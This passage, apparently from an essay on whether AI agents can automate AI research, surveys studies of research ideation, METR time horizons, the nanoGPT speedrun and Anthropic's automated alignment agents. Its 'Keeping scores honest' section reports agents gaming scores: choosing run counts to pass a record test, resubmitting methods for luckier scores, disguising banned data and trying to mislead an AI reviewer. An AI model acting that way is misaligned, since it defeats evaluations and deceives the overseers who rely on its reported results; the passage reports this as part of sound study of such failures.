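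Hidden tests work only where a program can grade the result. A team can't use them to determine whether an ambiguous experiment supports its theory, or whether 20 promising changes will work together at full scale. For those questions, agents would have to assess each other's evidence, as good human reviewers do. Models lacked the necessary judgment about what to believe in the TasteVal tests.

### Decisions that belong to the owners

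Even if agents could settle every technical question, someone would still have to decide how much to spend on research and what risks to take. In *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert doubts that companies will let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute. A reader commented that the scenario Lambert was criticising assumes AI that beats people at every part of AI research, including whatever important work people still do. Such a system would presumably allocate compute better than an executive could.

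Both could be right, because Lambert is writing about authority and the reader about ability. An AI might plan a year of experiments better than anyone at the company and still need an executive's approval. Waiting for approval could slow the research, but it wouldn't mean the AI couldn't do it. Likewise, a company can have people negotiate contracts with data suppliers and chip operators, just as its human researchers now leave them to colleagues.

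The AI would still need to give its owners an accurate account of what it had done. Executives can't check thousands of experiments, so a report that omits the failed ones could lead them to waste a large training run. Writing an accurate report takes honesty and a sense of what the reader needs to know, but not much charm.

AI research therefore requires the ability to judge other researchers' results and report one's own accurately, but not social skill in the usual sense, such as persuading people, reading their moods and managing rivalries. Erdil and Barnett's point about human teams is stronger while people and AI share the work, because an agent that can't work with people will slow them down.

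Removing social skill from the list of required skills brings automated AI research forward only if AI would otherwise have acquired that skill late. Anthropic's staff already take many of their everyday questions to Claude, so ordinary workplace conversation is unlikely to hold AI back. AI may take much longer to learn to win over a hostile negotiator or keep a client's trust for years. If so, AI could take over AI research while it was still bad at these tasks.

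## Open-ended exploration and new ideas

AI research seems to need open-ended exploration. Researchers sometimes start work without knowing exactly what they are looking for, and recognise a discovery only after they have made it. Critics of the single-threshold argument expect the ability to explore in this way to be among the last that AI acquires. AI can now make major discoveries when a program can check the answer, but it has done much worse with ideas that somebody has to try out before judging them.

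### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its products stay both novel and learnable to an observer. The products could be theorems, aircraft designs or game strategies. The observer tries to predict each product from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's average error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products.

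- The products are novel if a harder one always lies further ahead. For every *t* and every later *T*, there is some *T′* > *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- The products are learnable if seeing more of them always helps. Whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon knows all there is to know about static. Repeatedly switching it to unrelated kinds of noise doesn't make it open-ended either, because each channel is new but the earlier ones don't help to predict the next. Science has so far met both conditions, since new results keep surprising people and knowing the old results makes the new ones easier to follow.

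Open-endedness doesn't require general intelligence. Hughes and colleagues' leading example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who improved by studying them, but it could only play Go. AlphaGo could find these strategies because the rules of Go determine who wins.

Hughes and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 were general but not open-ended. These models learned from a fixed body of text, so an observer who knew that text well enough would eventually stop being surprised by their output. Hughes and colleagues expected models to become open-ended once they could form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do. Research agents now routinely form and test hypotheses, but they are still poor at keeping what they learn.

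The definition doesn't require a discovery to be worth having. Each observer decides which features of a product to predict. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up producing only obscure theorems.

### Objectives and stepping stones

A company that gives its AI a fixed objective, such as a lower prediction error, may miss useful discoveries. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who work on algorithms inspired by evolution, argued in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that a fixed objective can block the discoveries needed to reach it. An ambitious goal usually requires several earlier discoveries, which they call stepping stones. These often look nothing like the goal, so a search that keeps only what seems closer to the goal will throw them away.

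For example, a robot rewarded for moving closer to the exit of a maze may get stuck in a dead end just behind the exit, because the way out first leads away from it. A robot rewarded for reaching places it hasn't visited will leave the dead end and eventually find the way out.

Hughes and colleagues describe POET, a program that keeps inventing new terrains, trains a simulated agent on each, and occasionally moves agents between terrains. Earlier terrains serve as stepping stones, and some agents eventually master terrains they could not learn through direct training.

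AI research has also built on work done for other purposes. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and the researchers who designed the Transformer were mainly trying to translate sentences. A company that funded only work resembling a general-purpose assistant might have funded neither.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will find everything it needs by reducing one error on one kind of model, but a weaker reason to think that exploration requires general intelligence, since POET is a fairly simple program. Exploring without a fixed goal mostly requires compute and a tolerance for failed experiments. POET would stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every terrain it could create.

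Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed applying this kind of search to AI itself. He wrote that most researchers were following a "manual" path, inventing the components of intelligence one at a time and hoping that somebody would later fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He suggested instead building an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn how to produce general AI. It would have to discover network designs and learning rules, and create suitable environments for the networks to learn in. Clune thought creating the environments was the hardest of these tasks and the least studied.

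Clune's main evidence was that learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones. Programmers first tried to write computer vision programs by hand, then wrote detectors for features such as edges and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole task, which worked better. By 2019 automated search was also producing some of the best network designs for recognising images. Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was very unsure.

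### Discoveries that a program can check

The value of a discovery is sometimes clear immediately. For example, once a mathematician has stated a problem, a program can check a proposed proof line by line, however strange the idea behind it. AI made major progress on such problems in 2026.

On September 8 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can in three dimensions, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they took 88 hours. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios,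 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took part and that company executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

People, not the agents, chose the problem and found a promising approach to it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had posed the problem in 2000, and OpenAI's researchers set their new model to work on the remaining prize problems after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the outside force, a part of the equations most people overlooked, might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been pursuing that approach for about a year with the help of Anthropic's models. According to Live Science's *Why would you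 ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The Fourier transform is a better example of AI overturning what experts believed. It splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies, and the standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for a signal of *n* numbers. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps for both the Fourier transform and whole-number multiplication, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Mathematicians had widely believed that multiplication could not be done in fewer than about *n* log *n* steps.

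Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform can be computed in about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations, but no fewer, in the standard model of such computations. For a million numbers, this means roughly 4.5 million operations instead of the standard FFT's 20 million, ignoring constant factors that may matter a great deal in practice.

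These results have made part of what Clark wrote in May out of date. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, and he found it slightly discouraging that AI had not produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's Move 37, a move no expert expected. But he also suspected that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI, and this is harder to dismiss. Agents can try a million bad proofs and waste only compute, because the checker will reject them.

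Some problems in AI research have results that are easy to check, such as training a small model to a given accuracy in as little time as possible. A new kind of AI system is much harder to evaluate. A program can measure the system's performance, but the first version will probably do worse than existing systems that thousands of people have spent years refining. Researchers then have to work out whether the idea is bad or just undeveloped, which may take a lot of compute.

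### Ideas that somebody has to try

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University ran the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and from AI. Experts judged ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated its ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

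Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas were good. They randomly assigned 19 ideas from people and 24 from AI to 43 researchers, who had three months to carry them out and write short papers on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
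|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, though 43 projects are too few to show that they were worse. Scores before and after the projects were only weakly related in most cases, so even experts could tell little about an idea's worth from its description.

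The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. But newer studies have found some of the same weaknesses. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI take a project from idea to paper. Only one got past the early experiments.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turned each of a model's ideas into code, ran the experiment and returned a score, so that the model could learn from the results. In one version, the model received its earlier ideas with their scores, then combined the best ones and proposed new ones. Within ten rounds, this raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class. But two of the three models they tested soon stopped finding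 improvements. On a second task, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, the best AI solution took 19.7 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human solution.

In another version, Si and colleagues trained the model itself, rewarding it for ideas that scored well. The model's average idea improved but its best idea did not, because it settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. In research, the best idea matters far more than the average one. Stanley and Lehman's argument predicts this kind of failure, and it suggests that companies can't get exploration just by training harder on scores. Rewarding variety as well might help. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

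*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the kinds of ideas that people and language models produce. The researchers identified the earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then gave those earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human ideas more often set out to explain something, measure something or expose a weakness.

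The instructions may explain part of this difference. Chen and colleagues asked the models to look for gaps across a few papers, which encourages answers that combine those papers. The human authors had read much more and were free to start from an odd result in their own laboratory.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest study, had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that appeared in 2026. By the researchers' measure, the proposals agreed with the 2026 papers only about 18% as much as those papers agreed with one another. Groups of agents often picked the same topics and methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approach. For example, to reduce the time a model wasted loading parts of its network into memory, one human team retrained the model to reuse the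 parts it had already loaded. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts it would need next.

Comparing AI proposals with human papers can miss original ideas, since a brilliant idea might match nothing published that year. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. Reviewers rated the AI proposals' expected success at 50 out of 100 on average, compared with 71 for the human papers. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, averaging 47, so few of them looked like overlooked opportunities.

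This is real evidence of a weakness, but it has limits. Researchers had already carried out the ideas in the human papers and found them worth publishing, while nobody had filtered the models' proposals that way. Ratings of expected success are also forecasts of the kind that experts got wrong in the 2025 experiment. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the better ones, scored above the human papers for soundness and contribution but below them for expected success.

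### Whether general intelligence needs a new method

Current models' weak research ideas needn't hold AI research back for long if the models keep improving. The critics' best argument is that this improvement may stop short of general intelligence. Today's leading models all come from roughly the same method, which is to train a large network on text and then on problems with checkable answers. If this method can't produce general intelligence, however well anyone refines it, AI might take over all the refining and still be unable to find the method that would work, because finding it takes abilities that the current method can't produce.

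Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a better method exists because intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. He offers the human brain as proof that such a core exists, and expects AI built on that core to need very little training compute compared with language models.

If the critics are right, the single-threshold argument fails under any definition of AI research. If the term covers only what companies do today, AI may be able to do it soon, but *d*, the time from automated AI research to general intelligence, could be decades. If it also covers finding the new method, *d* may be short, but *R*, the year AI can do AI research, is no earlier than *G*, the year general intelligence would have arrived anyway.

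People in this dispute often cite belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts, which Judea Pearl published in 1982. A computer from the 1960s could have run it, and one can even do it on an abacus. The field lacked the idea, and it isn't obvious that faster chips or a thousand tireless programmers would have produced it sooner.

But Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962 as a way of correcting errors in transmitted messages. David MacKay and Radford Neal recognised the connection in the 1990s. An AI that had read everything could have pointed Pearl to Gallager's paper, or told people working on probability that a solution already existed. Chen and colleagues found that models connect separate lines of work too often, but this example suggests the habit may be more useful than it looks.

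The example doesn't settle the matter. Gallager hadn't seen that his method applied to probability problems in general, and Pearl at first used his only on networks without loops, where it gives exact answers. The big advance was to use the method as a good approximation almost everywhere, and somebody had to see that this was worth trying.

#### Routine and frontier research

Some defenders of short timelines accept the distinction between routine and frontier research and try to use it to support their view. In routine research, developers apply known methods to give a model new skills, for instance by collecting examples and building practice problems, while frontier research develops skills or theories that nobody has yet. They argue that routine research is mostly a fixed set of skills, so people could train AI to do it with existing methods.

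An AI that could do only routine research could still find out what the current model is bad at, create suitable training material and train the next version. Each version would have more skills than the last, and eventually one might be able to do frontier research. On this view, AI could get there by repeatedly applying an existing method, without any new ideas from people.

The single-threshold argument would still hold if skills accumulate in this way, but they might not. Routine research needs some way to tell good work from bad, and frontier research lacks one. Training on scores also made the ideas from Si and colleagues' model less adventurous. Even if the process works, it could take many training runs, each lasting months, so *d* might not be short.

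Finding the new method may not require general intelligence. Clune points out that Darwinian evolution, which he calls "remarkably unintelligent", produced the human mind. Evolution used too much computation for a company to copy it directly, but a search guided by models trained on the scientific literature should waste much less. If Byrnes is right that the new method needs little compute, testing candidates could also take little. People could also discover the method themselves with very capable tools.

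#### The blurred line between old and new methods

Others deny that there is a sharp line between improving an old method and inventing a new one. AlphaGo looked like a breakthrough, but earlier game-playing programs had already used each of its main parts: learning through self-play, searching ahead by sampling possible games, and the same type of network. DeepMind's engineers combined these parts skilfully, and the result worked extremely well. If most new methods are combinations of this kind, an AI that tests thousands of combinations will sometimes find one, and the scientific literature contains many old ideas that nobody has tried at modern scale.

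The critics can grant that the difference is one of degree and still argue that AI might become less useful as research depends more on insight and less on labour, and that the most important advances might be those that depend most on insight. Their opponents point out that many past claims about what AI could never do were wrong, which is a good reason for caution about any claimed limit. But success at many tasks that people have already defined is weak evidence that AI can invent a new kind of AI.

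A new method might also arrive soon whoever finds it. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If *a* years have passed since the last great advance, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*).

The Transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years for something equally important is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that it arrives within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

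This estimate is a useful reply to anyone who thinks general intelligence must be far off because it needs a new method. It is a rough forecast because the rule uses only one number. The next great advance also might not be the one that general intelligence requires. And the estimate doesn't support the single-threshold argument, because it doesn't predict whether AI or people will make the discovery.

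#### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could test AI on discoveries that people have already made. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 2017, give it compute for experiments, and see whether it comes up with anything as good as the Transformer. Success would be strong evidence against the critics, but failure would be weaker evidence for them, because a model trained on so much less text might simply be weak. In a smaller test of this sort, two models failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found.

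The sources of future progress will be more informative. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research by the company's own estimate, so its share of the important new ideas should soon become clear. If the blurred-line view is right, AI should start to produce methods that other researchers adopt and build on, small ones at first. If the critics are right, AI will mostly tune and combine known techniques while people still supply the rare large advances. The lack of new components in the TasteVal submissions fits the critics' view, but the human experts invented none either, and such small experiments leave little room to invent a new kind of AI.

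The hardest test will come if the current method stops improving. Companies would then have a huge supply of automated researchers and a strong reason to have them look for new methods. If the AI found methods that restarted progress within a year or so, the critics would have been wrong about what exploration requires. If progress stalled for a long time despite far more research effort than people alone could provide, that would be good evidence that AI had automated only the routine part of the work.

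## What AI agents achieve when results can be scored

Many research tasks inside an AI company are scored tasks, meaning that a program can grade the result. For example, if the goal is to train a small model to a given prediction error in fewer steps, a program can count the steps. If enough of AI research consists of scored tasks, AI could take over most of the work without the judgment that critics say it needs.

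In a typical scored task, an agent gets a working training program, a compute limit and rules about what it may change. It edits the program, runs it, reads the score and tries again. Even an agent with poor judgment can succeed if it can make enough attempts. If one idea in 100 works, an agent that tries 300 independent ideas has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Developers can also use the same grading program to help train the model behind the agent, by rewarding whatever led to high scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method, called reinforcement learning, with recent gains in coding and mathematics.

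### Agents against skilled people

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven scored research tasks. The best agents tried ideas much faster than human experts and scored about four times as high when both had two hours. The experts gained more from extra time, scoring slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours and about twice as high when both had 32.

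Newer agents have surpassed that result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

They also updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on each task, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

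chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 75% of nine-hour tasks, and its horizon for 80% success would be just under seven hours.

The longest time horizon of any AI agent was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

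The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

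Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

The larger limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it timed knew no more about each project than a new employee would. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. The November update added some tasks that are harder to score, and models are improving on those too. But in one such task, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

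### Eighteen models and one training program

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 AI models as agents on a version scored by the number of training steps. The agents could change the optimizer and related settings. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company's report, describes 153 runs, each with eight AI chips and no internet access. Agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

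| Model | Steps after one day | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made half its progress after the first day, so unlike the agents of 2024, it could make use of extra time. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run for each model. Even so, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared the models by time, number of experiments or amount of text written.

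Almost all the models found the same good ideas and differed mainly in how well they tested them. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, so it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but might help together. One of these late tests saved 31 steps.

Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, agents measured the variation themselves. They were more careful than Fable 5.1 in the TasteVal tests, where it rarely repeated an experiment. The rules may have encouraged this, because an agent had to train the model eight times to claim a record.

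### How deep the improvements go

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, whereas human contestants invented the Muon optimizer for the speedrun in 2024.

An ordinary optimizer tends to change a layer of the network strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon rescales each change so that all directions get about the same strength. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon would make each of them roughly 1. This takes little computation because Muon applies a short formula several times instead of working out the directions one by one. Muon cut the speedrun's training time by about a fifth, and the makers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

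The program that Prime Intellect gave its agents already used Muon, so they were refining a human invention. Kimi K3, for example, noticed that Muon's formula left the strengths anywhere between 0.68 and 1.13, and found new settings that brought them almost exactly to 1. This looked better in theory, but the score showed that the model trained slightly worse, so Kimi K3 dropped the change.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) graded the depth of all 77 records set in the main speedrun by March 2026. Its top grade, "breakthrough", was for new research that others adopted widely, such as Muon. Four records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and METR graded all four shallow or moderate. One of these agents did notice that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

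Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR found that these records looked much like other recent entries, most of which were not deep either. METR also didn't know how much the human partners had contributed or how many attempts had failed.

Deep ideas may matter less than the comparison with Muon suggests. The 77 records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. An agent limited to shallow and moderate changes could in principle have made most of the progress.

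However, many of those changes used techniques that other researchers had already invented. Muon was the only original idea in the first 20 records, while a third of the later records used original ideas. A frontier company already uses most of the known techniques, so its position is more like the later stage of the speedrun. The speedrun total also does not count how much Muon helped the companies that used it in far larger models.

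Agents have briefly held the record. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that two agents had done about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and that one had cut the record to 2,930 steps, from a human best of 2,990. By August, human contestants had lowered it to 2,600. They may well have had help from AI, but they evidently found improvements that the agents had missed.

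### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Scores can also measure how well a model behaves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) details Anthropic's comparison of agents with safety researchers. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's false belief. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any result, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score.

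The score combined three to five tests of the same misbehaviour. For each test, the grading program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so agents had to improve the model on every test. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

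For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests.

The 28 researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea produced an overall improvement without damaging the model's other abilities.

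The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above that method's true value. Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

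The agents' methods were often very similar. On the problem of agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. In a further experiment on two problems, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject any proposal that wasn't novel enough. The winning methods were then rated more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well as before, although separate tests of behaviour gave mixed results. Some of the agents' lack of originality may therefore be default behaviour that a company can change.

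A final experiment came closer to the feedback loop in the single-threshold argument. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt scored 65% on a combined measure of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but Anthropic's training had to address other problems too.

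### Whether scored work is enough

The best case for scored work is that companies already use a score, prediction error, to guide pretraining research, their most expensive kind. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same data from its codebase. Since early 2026 the error has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. More compute and better data also reduce the error, so the figures don't show how much of the speedup is due to agents. They do show that frontier progress can be rapid on work that a program can score.

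Agents can also help people with this kind of work before they can do all of it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

But agents have mostly shown what they can do on small models, where the ideas that score best may not be the most valuable. METR cites research that found the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the Transformer. If one change saves 10% of the compute at every size, and another saves 5% on a small model but 50% on a frontier model, an agent that sees only the small model's score will choose the first, even though the second saves far more on the frontier model.

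A company can reduce this problem by testing changes at several sizes, but each attempt then takes much more computing. OpenRSI, a project that turns model development into scored tasks, has designed a task that tests optimizers on six models of increasing size. A single run takes 18,432 chip-hours, enough for about 37,000 of the half-hour experiments in the alignment study. Agents working at this scale can't make up for poor judgment with thousands of attempts. Even the largest of the six models, with about 2.5 billion weights, is far smaller than a frontier model.

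Work inside companies also seems much harder for AI than scored tasks of the same length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style time horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Any differences between the companies' methods and METR's are unlikely to fully explain such large gaps.

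#### Keeping scores honest

A company that wants to automate more of its research will try to score more of it, which gives agents more opportunities to cheat. In earlier experiments by Prime Intellect, some models exploited the statistical test for a new record by choosing how many runs to count. Prime Intellect then fixed the number at eight and required a slightly lower average error, so that a program with no real improvement would pass about once in a thousand tries. An AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of later checks.

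Anthropic's agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents disguised banned training data or tried to mislead the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Hidden tests and repeated measurements therefore seem able to control cheating on tasks like these, at least while agents aren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

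Preventing cheating doesn't help when nobody knows how to measure the goal. Anthropic's agents could work on the problem of lying because researchers had already built tests for it, but they had no tests for misbehaviour that nobody had noticed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. On these tasks, agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents would notice.

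Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by turning an open question into a forecast. Instead of judging whether an idea is good, which is a matter of opinion, they can ask whether it will beat an existing method, which can be tested. Trained models already predict such results better than some experts. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict what new kinds of misbehaviour will appear in the next generation of AI, using only what people knew about the previous one. A company could grade those predictions once the new generation existed, but each generation takes months to build, so it would collect graded examples far more slowly than from half-hour experiments.

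## Where AI agents fail on open-ended research

Chen and colleagues found that AI agents outperformed experienced researchers on problems where a program scores every attempt. In open-ended research, an agent must also decide what to try, what counts as evidence and when it has answered the question. Three tests in 2026 left many of those decisions to agents. The agents did most of the engineering well, but human judges rejected nearly all of their work.

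### Two questions from unpublished papers

Open-ended research has no automatic score, and peer review is a poor substitute for one. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent a set of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If the conference had repeated the review process, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

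In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried another method, called shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the authors' answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

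One of the two papers they used was about the personas of language models, which are stable styles of behaviour such as cheerfulness or caution. Training a model to be more cheerful changes its weights, and researchers can treat that change as a direction in the space of possible weights. The agent had to find out whether such directions can be measured and combined, and whether they affect behaviour that nobody trained for.

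The other paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A hospital might use it to predict from past records which new patients will need to come back. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the model may become less accurate without anyone noticing, because the hospital only learns the true outcomes later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when a change is harmless, such as a switch to different units. The alarm also had to use something distinctive about models like TabPFN.

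Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, more for computing, and full internet access. Each could get reviews of its drafts from a helper agent and three outside AI tools. The time limit was six days, including one that Kirgis and colleagues added after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a "weak reject".

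The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The engineering went better than expected. The agents debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except one bug in the scaffold, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The Personas agent also found that a model can take on the style of a harmful AI without acting harmfully, which its reviewer had not expected.

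### How the papers went wrong

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that the team spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures.

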